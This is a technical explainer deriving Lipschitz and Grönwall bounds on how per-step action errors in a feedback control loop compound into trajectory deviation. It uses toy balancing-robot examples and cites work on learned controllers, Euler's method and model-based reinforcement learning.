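# Lipschitz and Grönwall bounds on how far bounded action errors can push a trajectory

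## The control loop, and why a small action error does not stay small

In an autopilot or a walking robot, a feedback controller repeatedly observes the system's state and picks an action, and the system then moves to its next state. Any action may be slightly off because a sensor is noisy, a camera has shifted, or a neural network only approximates the intended rule. Engineers can often prove that the error is below some small limit at every step, and they want to conclude that the system ends up close to where it should be. Lipschitz and Grönwall bounds are the standard tools for getting from a limit on the error at each step to a limit on how far the whole path can stray.

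### The loop and its vocabulary

A toy balancing robot illustrates the terms. Its *state* $x$ is the list of numbers that describes its condition, here only its lean in degrees, so $x = 2$ means two degrees forward. The *action* $u$ is the correction from the motors, and $u = -0.6$ pushes the robot back by 0.6 degrees. The *dynamics* $f$ turn the current state and action into the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. This robot's dynamics are $f(x,u) = 1.5x + u$. An uncorrected lean therefore grows by half at each step, while $x = 2$ with $u = -0.6$ leads to $1.5 \times 2 - 0.6 = 2.4$.

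The *policy* $\pi$ picks the action from the state. Take $\pi(x) = -0.3x$, which picks $-0.6$ at a lean of 2. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the *closed-loop map* $F(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$, which takes a state straight to the next one. In the toy $F(x) = 1.2x$, so $F(2) = 2.4$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set up the loop in the same way for controllers that contain neural networks. (A policy as weak as the toy's loses the robot from every start except perfectly upright. It makes the arithmetic easy to follow.)

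Real states are longer lists of numbers. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, trained a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot and common benchmark. The controller reads 17 numbers and outputs six. Measuring how far apart two such states are requires a *norm*, a rule that turns a list of differences into a single size. Differences of 3 and 4 have size 5 in the Euclidean norm and size 4 in the max norm, which keeps only the largest entry.

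The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps under consideration. One HalfCheetah step lasts 0.05 seconds, so $H = 20$ covers one second. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and reward, a run is usually scored by its discounted return, which weights the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Albool and Shoukry trained with $\gamma = 0.98$, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 13 percent of an immediate one.

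That leaves the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) gives the usual definition, the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|g(x_1) - g(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs to a function $g$. For the toy's closed-loop map $L = 1.2$: two leans one degree apart are 1.2 degrees apart a step later. The policy's own constant is $L_\pi = 0.3$. The dynamics have one constant for the state, $L_x = 1.5$, and one for the action, $L_a = 1$. When $L$ is below 1, the closed loop pulls every pair of states together at every step. When it is above 1, at least some pairs move apart.

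### From a wrong observation to a wrong action

So far the policy has acted on the true state, but in practice it acts on an observation that may be wrong. If the observation error has size at most $\delta$, the action changes by at most $L_\pi \delta$. For example, if a tilt sensor is wrong by a third of a degree, the toy policy's action changes by at most 0.1 degrees.

The disturbance can also come from delayed data or a shifted camera. *STA* (2026) applies the same inequality to driving policies when one sensor's data arrive several steps late. The old frame accurately shows the road at an earlier moment, and its distance from the current frame serves as $\delta$, so the same delay produces a larger $\delta$ when the scene changes quickly. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms whose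 fixed camera has drifted because a mount moved or metal warmed up. The arm receives different commands because the image has changed, even though the scene has not.

A learned policy can add a further error, since it only approximates the policy it was meant to copy. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) adds the two contributions, $L_\pi \delta$ from the sensor and the worst-case copying error from training, and passes the sum on to the dynamics. The origin of the error does not affect what happens next in the loop. The *action error* is the distance between the action taken and the action the nominal policy would take in the same state. It is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, where $\varepsilon$ is the total of the two contributions.

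A bound that uses $L_\pi$ can greatly overestimate the action error. Suppose a policy reacts steeply near upright but its motors saturate, so that at a lean of $x$ degrees it outputs $-10x$, cut off at $-1$ and $1$. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, so the bound allows a sensor error of 0.05 degrees to shift the action by as much as 0.5. At a lean of 2 degrees, however, the output is already cut off at $-1$, and the same sensor error does not change it. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) makes the general point that a large Lipschitz constant does not by itself show that a policy is fragile.

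A neural network verifier avoids this detour by bounding the action near one particular state. The tool that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, takes a function and a box of inputs. It bounds each nonlinear piece of the function above and below by linear functions, then combines these bounds into lower and upper limits on the output that hold for every input in the box. If a check is undecided, the tool splits the box into smaller ones and tries again. If the undisturbed action is 0.40 and the verifier returns the interval from 0.33 to 0.45, then $\varepsilon = 0.07$, the distance to the farther end. Half the width of the interval, 0.06, would be too small. In the worst case, the undisturbed action is at one end of the interval, and $\varepsilon$ is twice the half-width. Huang and colleagues include this factor of two in their bound.

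### What a per-step certificate promises

A *per-step certificate* is a proof that, for every allowed disturbance of the observation in a given state, the action changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build theirs into training. They take the box of all observations within $\delta$ of the current state in the max norm and propagate it through the policy network layer by layer. They represent the box as a zonotope, a centre point plus a list of directions along which the set extends. The exact set of outputs is intractable to compute for common networks, so each nonlinear layer produces a slightly enlarged set. The final set contains every action the policy could choose for any observation in the box, and training penalises its size.

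The method guarantees that the action stays in the set even if an adversary picks the worst observation in the box, by any method. This guarantee covers only the one state at the centre of the box. During training, the simulator receives a single action, the centre of the action set, and moves to a single next state. The method then draws a new box of the same size around that state. The new box does not account for what the other actions in the set would have done to the robot.

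Wendl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and check the closed loop separately with reachability analysis, which carries forward a set containing all states the system could have reached and adds the sensor error anew at every step. Their policies passed these checks for observation errors up to nine times larger than policies from standard training did. On a navigation task, one toolbox took about 2 seconds to verify their policy and 423 seconds to verify the standard one. But existing toolboxes cannot handle the complex contact dynamics of MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind HalfCheetah and many other benchmarks. For such robots, an engineer may well have $\varepsilon$ but no reachable set, which makes a bound that needs only $\varepsilon$ and a few constants tempting.

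Albool and Shoukry, for example, trained a HalfCheetah controller with a penalty on the width of the certified action interval. For observation errors up to 0.05 times each sensor's typical spread, they report an interval half-width of 0.0455 on actions that run from $-1$ to $1$, which is tight for a running robot. By the factor of two above, this corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of up to 0.091 per motor at a state where that half-width holds. A single $\varepsilon$ for a whole run must hold at every state the run visits, not just on average. Their formal guarantee for the closed loop covers a linear approximation of the simulator along logged runs, and they tested the approximation's link to the simulator empirically.

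Certificates for policies with a short menu of actions can promise more. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, add random Gaussian noise to the observation many times, let the network vote on each noisy copy, and take the winning action. If the winner has a share $p_1$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_2$, the action stays the same under any disturbance of Euclidean size up to

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

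where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a vote of 90 to 10 percent, $R$ is about 0.13. An unchanged action is an action error of zero, and if the error is zero at every step then nothing accumulates. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out how brittle this is: one step at which the guarantee fails can leave the certificate on the total reward of the episode empty. With continuous actions such as motor torques the situation is worse from the start. There Sun and colleagues can bound the range of the action, but a tiny disturbance will normally change it a little. Every step then contributes something.

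Some certificates are weaker still because they hold only with a chosen probability. The radius that Huang and colleagues report, for example, is for a camera pose drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and some poses can exceed it. The argument in the rest of this section needs an $\varepsilon$ that always holds.

### Three steps of drift

In the *nominal trajectory*, the toy robot starts perfectly upright and there are no action errors, so the policy always outputs 0 and the robot stays at 0 forever. The *perturbed trajectory* starts from the same place, but every action comes out 0.1 degrees too far forward, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

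At step 1 the policy picks 0, the motors deliver 0.1, and the robot leans by 0.1 degrees. At step 2 the policy therefore acts in a state the nominal run never visited. It picks $-0.03$, as its rule prescribes for a lean of 0.1, and the motors deliver 0.07. The dynamics also increase the old lean to 0.15, so the robot now leans by 0.22 degrees. Of this, 0.12 is the first error after one pass through the closed loop, and 0.10 is the new error. At step 3 the policy picks $-0.066$, the motors deliver 0.034, and the lean becomes 0.364.

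The per-step certificate held throughout, so no action was off by more than 0.1, and the motors' output also stayed within 0.1 of the nominal run's. But the *state deviation* $e_t$, the distance between the perturbed and nominal states at step $t$, still grew. If the errors keep pushing in the same direction, it passes 10 degrees at step 17.

With the firmer policy $\pi(x) = -x$, the closed-loop map is $F(x) = 0.5x$, and the same action errors produce leans of only 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, which never exceed 0.2. This policy is more sensitive to sensor error. Its constant is $L_\pi = 1$, so the tilt error of a third of a degree that caused an action error of 0.1 under the weak policy now causes one of 0.33. Even then the lean stays below 0.67 degrees. Picking the policy with the smaller $\varepsilon$ would be a mistake here, because how the closed loop changes existing deviations matters much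 more.

Several papers on learned controllers describe this problem. Al Makdah and colleagues warn that a robustness guarantee for the controller as a static input-output function may not carry over to the closed loop. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that when a policy imitates an expert, its error along its own trajectory can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's states. In *CMR*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound the reward that a walking humanoid loses to sensor noise, and their bound contains the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics raised to the power $H$. They conclude that minor noise can cause severe degradation over a long horizon when that constant is at least 1, although the power grows only when the constant is above 1. Their bound is an upper limit, and a real robot may lose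 far less reward.

### How far, and out of what

Whether a deviation of 10 degrees matters depends on what the robot must avoid. A *safe set* is a region of states that the system must not leave. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) defines safety as forward invariance, which means that any trajectory starting in the set stays in it for all time. A weaker, finite-horizon requirement is that the state stays in the set up to step $H$.

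In many cases, a bound on the state deviation $e_t$ would settle whether the perturbed trajectory stays in the safe set. Suppose the nominal trajectory always stays at least $d$ from the edge of the set. If $e_t$ is at most $d$ at every step up to $H$, the perturbed trajectory cannot leave during those steps. In the toy example, the safe set extends 10 degrees either side of upright, so the nominal run has $d = 10$. Under the steady push, the robot stays in the safe set for 16 steps with the weak policy and leaves on the next, while with the firm policy it never comes near the edge.

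In the toy example, we can compute the states directly. For a robot with 17 state variables and a neural network in the loop, the engineer knows $\varepsilon$ and perhaps some Lipschitz constants, and needs to know how far the state can be from the nominal one at step $H$ and whether it can leave the safe set on the way. The standard bound is the effect of one step's error multiplied by $(L^H - 1)/(L - 1)$, which is about 106 for the weak policy at 17 steps.

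## Deriving the bound step by step

The factor of 106 comes out of a short argument that needs only the triangle inequality and a geometric sum.

### A single step

Write $x_t$ for the nominal state and $\tilde x_t$ for the perturbed one. The nominal run follows $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$. In the perturbed run each action is off by some $d_t$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\tilde x_{t+1} = f(\tilde x_t,\ \pi(\tilde x_t) + d_t).$$

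After this step the runs differ partly because they differed before it and partly because the latest action was wrong. To separate these contributions, the proof uses a state that neither run need visit, $F(\tilde x_t)$. The perturbed run would have gone there if its latest action had been right. A detour through this state cannot be shorter than the direct distance, so

$$\|\tilde x_{t+1} - x_{t+1}\| \le \|\tilde x_{t+1} - F(\tilde x_t)\| + \|F(\tilde x_t) - F(x_t)\|.$$

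The first term on the right compares two actions taken in the same state. They are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so the term is at most $L_a\varepsilon$. The second compares two states under the same closed-loop map, and is at most $L e_t$. Together,

$$e_{t+1} \le L e_t + L_a \varepsilon.$$

For the toy robot with the weak policy, $L = 1.2$, $L_a = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. From the lean of 0.22 degrees at step 2, the inequality allows at most $1.2 \times 0.22 + 0.1 = 0.364$ at step 3, which is the lean the robot in fact had. (Here $\varepsilon$ limits the error in the states the perturbed run visits, and for that reason $L$ belongs to the nominal policy's loop.)

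Both constants must hold wherever the two runs go. In *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025) combine the constants of the dynamics by assuming that the next states differ by at most $L_x$ times the difference in state plus $L_a$ times the difference in action. They replace a slow optimising controller with a table of stored solutions, and they need this inequality for only one step. If a stored action takes the system from some state to a point inside the safe set, at distance $d$ from its edge, the same action is safe from every allowed state within $d/L_x$ of the original one. Over many steps the policy also reacts to the deviation, so the assumption gives $L \le L_x + L_a L_\pi$. For the toy system this bound is 1.8, well above the true value of 1.2, because it ignores that the policy pushes against the lean.

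### Adding up the steps

The inequality holds at every step, so we can substitute it into itself:

$$\begin{aligned} e_1 &\le L e_0 + L_a\varepsilon \\ e_2 &\le L^2 e_0 + L_a\varepsilon\,(1 + L) \\ e_3 &\le L^3 e_0 + L_a\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2) \end{aligned}$$

After $H$ steps the bracket holds $S = 1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}$. Multiplying $S$ by $L$ moves every term up one power, so $LS - S = L^H - 1$, and for $L \ne 1$

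$$e_H \le L^H e_0 + L_a\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

When $L = 1$ the fraction is undefined, but $S$ is then a sum of $H$ ones, so the second term becomes $H L_a\varepsilon$. Przybyłowicz and Wiącek (2026), in *On the error of the Euler scheme for approximation of solutions*, state the same result, including for $L = 1$, as the discrete version of Grönwall's lemma. The result holds for any nonnegative $L$.

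The running example uses $L_a = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.05$. Both runs start from the same state, so $e_0 = 0$. An error $k$ steps before the end contributes up to $0.01 \times 1.05^k$. Over 100 steps, the first error can contribute 1.25 and the last only 0.01. The first ten errors make up 39 percent of the total bound.

No proof that uses only $L$, $L_a$, $\varepsilon$ and $H$ can give a smaller factor, because the bound must also cover systems that reach it. Every inequality above becomes an equality when the system has a single state variable, $F(x) = Lx$, and every action error pushes the state by the full $\varepsilon$ in the same direction. The weak toy policy under its steady push is an example. A smaller bound requires more information, such as the directions in which the loop stretches deviations. Most real systems have enough such structure that the actual deviation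 is far smaller than the bound.

### Contracting, neutral and expanding loops

Changing $L$ by five percent in either direction changes the running example completely:

| Step | $L = 0.95$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.10 | 0.126 |
| 50 | 0.185 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 2.0 | 3,460 |

The three bounds are still close at step 10. They separate clearly after about $1/|L - 1|$ steps, which is 20 here, so a ten-step test would hardly distinguish the three loops.

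When $L$ is below 1, the powers of $L$ shrink to zero and the bound approaches $L_a\varepsilon/(1 - L)$, which is 0.2 here. At a deviation of 0.2, the loop removes five percent, or 0.01, per step, and the next action error can add back the same amount. The effect of a difference in starting states also shrinks, so an initial deviation of 1 contributes only 0.006 after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* uses the same kind of weights for a stable loop, where the influence of an imitation error decays exponentially with its age.

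*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) includes a worked case with many state variables, in which the deviation $z_t$ from the optimal trajectory follows $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B d_t$, where $A$ is the closed-loop matrix and $d_t$ is the action error. The proof uses a weighted square of the deviation, $z^\top P z$. At each step this quantity shrinks by a fixed fraction, then grows by at most a constant proportional to the square of the largest action error. It therefore satisfies the recursion above with a coefficient between one half and 1, and the deviation never exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest action error. The weights in $P$ matter because even a stable matrix can increase the ordinary Euclidean norm of some deviations for a step.

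At $L = 1$ the loop neither corrects nor amplifies earlier errors. For example, if a drone follows speed commands without checking its position, each error moves it a little and the displacement stays. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the horizon.

A bound can also appear linear in the number of steps when one of its constants grows with the horizon. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, restrict a safety controller to extreme actions, such as full left or full right, and bound the resulting loss in safety margin. If every allowed action is within $C$ of an extreme one, the loss after $K$ steps is at most $K L_a L_V C$, where $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the function that assigns to each state the best margin the controller can still achieve. In an expanding system, $L_V$ can grow exponentially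 with the horizon because it includes the effect of a small displacement on the rest of the trajectory.

In the running example, where the per-step growth factor is above 1, the bound eventually grows by five percent per step and so doubles about every 14 steps. Early errors contribute most of the bound, so later accuracy reduces it very little. If all action errors stopped after step 50, the bound at step 100 would fall only from 26 to 24.

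### When the constant changes along the way

A single $L$ has to cover the worst step of the whole run. A walking robot may be hard to disturb while both feet are on the ground and easy to disturb as a foot lands. If step $t$ has its own constant $L_t$ and its own error limit $\varepsilon_t$, the same substitution gives

$$e_H \le \Big(\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} L_t\Big) e_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \Big(\prod_{t=j+1}^{H-1} L_t\Big) L_a \varepsilon_j.$$

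Each error is multiplied by the constants of all later steps. *Statistical Error Bounds for Generative Solvers of Chaotic PDEs* (2026) proves this form by induction and applies it to learned simulators, which feed their own output back in as the next input.

Suppose a run has 50 steps, ten with $L_t = 1.3$ and forty with $L_t = 0.95$, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ throughout. If the ten expanding steps come first, the bound rises to 0.43 and then falls to 0.23 by the end. If they come last, it ends at 2.8. Using 1.3 for every step gives a final bound of about 16,600. The order matters because contracting steps can only reduce deviations that already exist.

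*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) derives the same sum of products for multi-step reasoning and planning, with two errors per step, one from mispredicting the next state and one from choosing a different action than the reference run. The reference run follows a fixed list of actions, so the constants describe only the dynamics. According to the paper, comparing two controllers that react to the state requires a further term for the reaction. In the recursion above, $L$ already includes this reaction because $F$ includes the policy.

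### How accurate, and for how long

An engineer usually starts from a tolerance $D$, such as the distance between the nominal trajectory and the edge of the safe set, and asks how accurate the actions have to be. With $e_0 = 0$ and $L \ne 1$, the formula rearranges to

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{D}{L_a}\cdot\frac{L - 1}{L^H - 1}.$$

The bound never decreases as $H$ grows, so an $\varepsilon$ that is small enough for step $H$ is also small enough for every earlier step. For $D = 1$ and $L = 1.05$, the largest allowed action error is 0.0048 over 50 steps, 0.00038 over 100 steps, and about 0.000003 over 200 steps, which would be hard for a motor to achieve.

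When $\varepsilon$ is fixed and $L$ is above 1, the longest horizon the bound can cover is

$$H \le \frac{\ln\big(1 + D(L-1)/(L_a\varepsilon)\big)}{\ln L}.$$

In the running example this is $\ln 6/\ln 1.05 = 36.7$, so the guarantee covers 36 steps. Making the actions ten times more accurate extends it to 80 steps, a second factor of ten extends it to 127, and a third to 174. As the error shrinks, the gain from each factor of ten approaches $\ln 10/\ln 1.05$, or about 47 steps. At $L = 1$, the first tenfold improvement would extend the horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. At $L = 0.95$, any error up to 0.05 is acceptable for as long as the system runs.

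Reducing $L$ is therefore often more effective than reducing $\varepsilon$, as it was for the toy robot. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, lowering $L$ from 1.05 to 1.025 extends the guarantee from 127 steps to 223. To reach 223 steps without lowering $L$, the engineer would have to make $\varepsilon$ about a hundred times smaller.

### Continuous time and the length of a step

Physical systems move continuously, and many papers state the bound for a differential equation. Let $\lambda$ be the largest rate, per second, at which the closed loop pulls two states apart in proportion to their distance, and let $b$ be the fastest rate at which an action error can add new deviation. Then

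$$\frac{d}{dt}\,e(t) \le \lambda\, e(t) + b.$$

Multiplying by $\exp(-\lambda t)$ turns the terms with $e(t)$ into the derivative of a single product, $\exp(-\lambda t)\,e(t)$. Integrating from 0 to $T$, with no deviation at the start, gives

$$e(T) \le b\,\frac{\mathrm{e}^{\lambda T} - 1}{\lambda},$$

where the upright $\mathrm{e}$ is the number 2.718…, and the fraction becomes $T$ when $\lambda = 0$.

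*Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (Cheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for a policy that imitates an expert. The bound multiplies the largest action error along the expert's trajectory by a factor called the amplification gain. The paper's training method aims to reduce that error by teaching the policy to match how fast the expert's actions change as well as the actions themselves. With only 10,000 recorded steps from a simulated two-legged walker, the method raised one algorithm's score from 2.7 to 82.3. The score measures reward, not state deviation, so this result supports the training method more than it tests the theorem.

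The discrete and continuous forms agree exactly when $L_a\varepsilon$ is the deviation that $b$ produces within one step and $L = \mathrm{e}^{\lambda\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the step length. How much a deviation can grow per second therefore depends on both $L$ and the time step. With $L = 1.05$, a deviation can grow 2.7-fold in a second at HalfCheetah's 0.05 seconds per step, and 130-fold at 0.01 seconds per step.

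Suppose an engineer doubles the control rate in the running example, which uses 0.05 seconds per step. The correct new constant is $\sqrt{1.05}$, about 1.025, and each step's error now adds at most 0.0049. Five seconds now take 200 steps, and the bound is still 26. If the engineer keeps 1.05 and 0.01 from the old model, the bound after 200 steps is 3,460.

Some versions of the lemma ignore the system's stability. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) bounds how far the state can move between two interactions, and replaces $\lambda$ with its absolute value before applying Grönwall's inequality. The resulting bound is valid, but it treats a contracting system as an expanding one. With $\lambda = -1$ per second and $b = 1$, the replacement raises the bound after five seconds from 0.99 to 147. *IGT-OMD* (2026), which analyses a learning algorithm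 with delayed feedback, describes the exponential factor in its own bound as an artifact of a lemma that ignores stability.

Another common shortcut multiplies the total input $bT$ by the full exponential, which gives $bT\mathrm{e}^{\lambda T}$. In the running example, this is 128 after five seconds instead of 26. Feng and colleagues use this version to prove that rapid switching between extreme actions can follow a smooth control as closely as desired if the steps are short enough. The two controls may be far apart at any instant, but their differences cancel over each short interval. The extra factor doesn't affect this proof, which only requires the error to tend to zero, but it would weaken a numerical safety guarantee.

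### From Grönwall to Euler's method

Thomas Hakon Grönwall proved the first version of the inequality in 1919, in a paper on how the solutions of differential equations depend on a parameter. He spelled his name Gronwall after emigrating to the United States, and both spellings are still in use. Richard Bellman proved a slightly more general version in 1943, in work on the stability of linear differential equations, and many texts name the inequality after both men.

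The discrete version is a standard tool in numerical analysis, especially for Euler's method, which approximates the solution of a differential equation by computing the slope at the current point, moving along it for a time $h$, and repeating. Each step adds an error of at most a constant times $h^2$ and multiplies any existing error by at most $1 + hK$, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the slope function. This is the same recursion as for action errors, with $L = 1 + hK$. Since $(1 + hK)^N \le \mathrm{e}^{KNh}$, the error at time $T = Nh$ is at most a constant times $h(\mathrm{e}^{KT} - 1)/K$. The total error is of order $h$ rather than $h^2$ because covering a fixed time $T$ takes $T/h$ steps. *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that one-step errors of order $h^{p+1}$ add up to a total error of order $h^p$, and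 *Randomised one-step time integration methods for deterministic operator differential equations* (2021) gives an equivalent lemma.

*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the argument to a closed loop with a randomised policy. At each step, the expected error grows by a factor of at most $1 + h(L_x + L_a L_\pi)$, plus a term of order $h^2$. The dynamics constants $L_x$ and $L_a$ are now measured per unit of time.

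The analogy with Euler's method breaks down in one respect, because a smaller step $h$ reduces a simulation's error, but a controller whose actions are off by $\varepsilon$ stays off by $\varepsilon$ however often it acts. Przybyłowicz and Wiącek study both kinds of error together, for equations with a time delay whose slopes are computed with a relative error of about $\delta$. When the slope function is Lipschitz, the total error is at most a constant times $h + \delta$. In their simulations, which also covered less regular equations, smaller steps reduced the error at low noise levels, but at higher noise levels the error levelled off. A bounded action error corresponds to $\delta$, so running the control loop faster leaves the worst case at $b(\mathrm{e}^{\lambda T} - 1)/\lambda$.

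### The same recursion for learned models

The derivation does not require the one-step error to come from an action. In model-based reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns to predict the next state and plans by feeding its predictions back into the model, so each wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, bound this error when the environment is random. The model then predicts a probability distribution, so they measure its error with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the environment moves a point left or right by 1 at random, and the model predicts moves of 1.1. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, which matches the error in each move. Total variation, another common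 measure, is at its maximum of 1, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, because the two distributions have no outcome in common.

If the model is within $\Delta$ of the environment after one step, from every state and for every action, then after $n$ steps under the same fixed actions the distance is at most

$$\Delta\,(1 + \bar K + \bar K^2 + \dots + \bar K^{n-1}),$$

where $\bar K$ is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants. The proof again takes a detour. One route applies the model to the environment's true distribution and leads to the model's constant. The other applies the environment to the model's predicted distribution and leads to the environment's constant. Both are valid, so the smaller one counts. Asadi and colleagues also show that the bound is exact, using a linear system with a constant push like the toy robot's.

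Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, give the continuous-time version for neural networks that learn the slope function of a physical system. The trajectory error is at most the largest slope error times $(\mathrm{e}^{Lt} - 1)/L$. Their $L$ is a rate per unit of time, so a value below 1 does not mean that the system contracts, and the bound still grows exponentially with $L = 0.5$. They use the bound to explain why a network with a very small slope error can still diverge over a long run.

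Forcing the Lipschitz constant down makes a network fit the data less well, because its output can change only slowly with its input. Asadi and colleagues tested this on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They limited the size of the weights in the learned model, trained a policy inside it, and ran the policy in the real task. On both tasks, the best policies came from models with an intermediate limit.

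## At which states the action error is measured, and whose constant applies

The recursion $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + L_a\varepsilon$ requires a bound on the action error at the states the perturbed run visits. Engineers usually test a learned policy on recordings of the policy it copies, and these contain only nominal states. A bound on the error at nominal states still bounds the state deviation, but with a different Lipschitz constant, which may be much larger and is often unknown.

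### Two ways to split one step

Suppose a policy $\hat\pi$, such as a neural network trained to copy the nominal policy $\pi$, drives the perturbed run. Its closed-loop map is $\hat F(x) = f(x, \hat\pi(x))$, with Lipschitz constant $\hat L$. The perturbed run follows $\tilde x_{t+1} = \hat F(\tilde x_t)$ and the nominal run follows $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$.

The derivation in the previous section took a detour through $F(\tilde x_t)$, the state the nominal policy would have reached from the perturbed state. This gives the nominal-loop bound

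$$e_{t+1} \le L_a\,\|\hat\pi(\tilde x_t) - \pi(\tilde x_t)\| + L\,e_t .$$

A detour through $\hat F(x_t)$, the state the copy would have reached from the nominal state, works equally well. It gives the perturbed-loop bound

$$e_{t+1} \le L_a\,\|\hat\pi(x_t) - \pi(x_t)\| + \hat L\,e_t .$$

Both are correct, but their parts are not interchangeable. An action error measured on nominal states does not go with the nominal loop's constant.

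For the toy robot, combining the nominal policy's constant with the action error measured at nominal states gives a false bound. Let the nominal policy be the firm one, $\pi(x) = -x$, for which $L = 0.5$, and suppose a network has learned the copy $\hat\pi(x) = -0.3x + 0.1$. At the only nominal state, $x = 0$, the copy's action error is 0.1, so the combination gives a bound of 0.2 on the deviation. But the copy's closed-loop map is $\hat F(x) = 1.2x + 0.1$, so the robot leans just as it does under the weak policy with the steady push, and its lean passes 10 degrees at step 17.

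The perturbed-loop bound, with $\hat L = 1.2$ and an error of 0.1, predicts these leans exactly. The nominal-loop bound is also correct, but its action error grows with the lean. At $x$ degrees the two policies differ by $0.7x + 0.1$, which is 7.1 at a lean of 10. (With the steady push of the earlier sections the distinction made no difference, because a push that is the same in every state leaves the slope of the closed-loop map unchanged.)

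If the engineer knows how fast the difference between the policies can change from state to state, the two bounds can be connected. Let $L_e$ be the Lipschitz constant of $\hat\pi - \pi$. The action error in the perturbed state is then at most the error in the nominal state plus $L_e e_t$, so

$$e_{t+1} \le (L + L_a L_e)\,e_t + L_a\,\|\hat\pi(x_t) - \pi(x_t)\| .$$

For the toy copy, $L_e = 0.7$ and the coefficient is $0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2$, which equals $\hat L$. Cheng and colleagues use this step in the continuous-time bound from the previous section. Their growth rate is $\beta = L_x + L_a L_\pi + L_a L_e$, where the constants of the dynamics are rates per unit of time. All three terms are nonnegative, so $\beta$ is too, and the bound grows with time even when both closed loops contract. In the toy example, the same sum would be $1.5 + 1 + 0.7 = 3.2$.

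### Certificates that hold only in a region

Engineers usually bound the action error at the perturbed states by checking a whole region in advance, because they don't know exactly where the perturbed run will go. Suppose the per-step certificate and the constant $L$ hold at every state within distance $r$ of the nominal state at the same step. The recursion is then valid only while the perturbed run stays within $r$, which is part of what they want to prove.

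Induction avoids the circularity. The deviation starts at zero. If it has been at most $r$ at every step before $t$, then the recursion held at each of those steps, and $e_t$ is at most the bound from the previous section, $B_t = L_a\varepsilon\,(L^t - 1)/(L - 1)$. If $B_t$ is also at most $r$, the perturbed run is still inside the region at step $t$, and the argument repeats for the next step. For a contracting loop, $B_t$ never exceeds $L_a\varepsilon/(1-L)$, so the single condition $L_a\varepsilon/(1-L) \le r$ keeps the perturbed run inside the region at every step.

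For an expanding loop, the induction eventually stops. In the running example with $L = 1.05$, $L_a\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, the bound is 0.96 at step 36 and 1.02 at step 37. The bound at step 37 is still valid because it depends only on earlier steps. There is no bound at step 38, because the state at step 37 may lie outside the region where the constants were checked. Deriving the bound of 26 at step 100 therefore requires $L$ and $\varepsilon$ to hold out to a distance of about 25 from the nominal trajectory, which for a physical robot may include states in which it has already fallen over.

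A run can get much worse once it leaves the region. Suppose the toy robot uses the firm policy, but its motors can push by at most 3 degrees per step. Up to a lean of 3 degrees, nothing changes and $L = 0.5$. Beyond that, the correction is stuck at $-3$, and the closed-loop map has slope 1.5. If the action error is at most 1.5, the induction holds and the lean never exceeds $1.5/(1 - 0.5) = 3$ degrees. With a steady error of 2, a calculation that ignores the region gives a limit of 4 degrees, but the actual leans are 2, 3, 3.5, 4.25, 5.4, 7.1, 9.6 and 13.4 degrees, so the robot leaves its safe set at step 8.

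The theorem of Cheng and colleagues assumes that both runs stay in a bounded set on which all the constants hold. To use the theorem as a safety guarantee, an engineer would have to prove that assumption separately, for example by the induction above.

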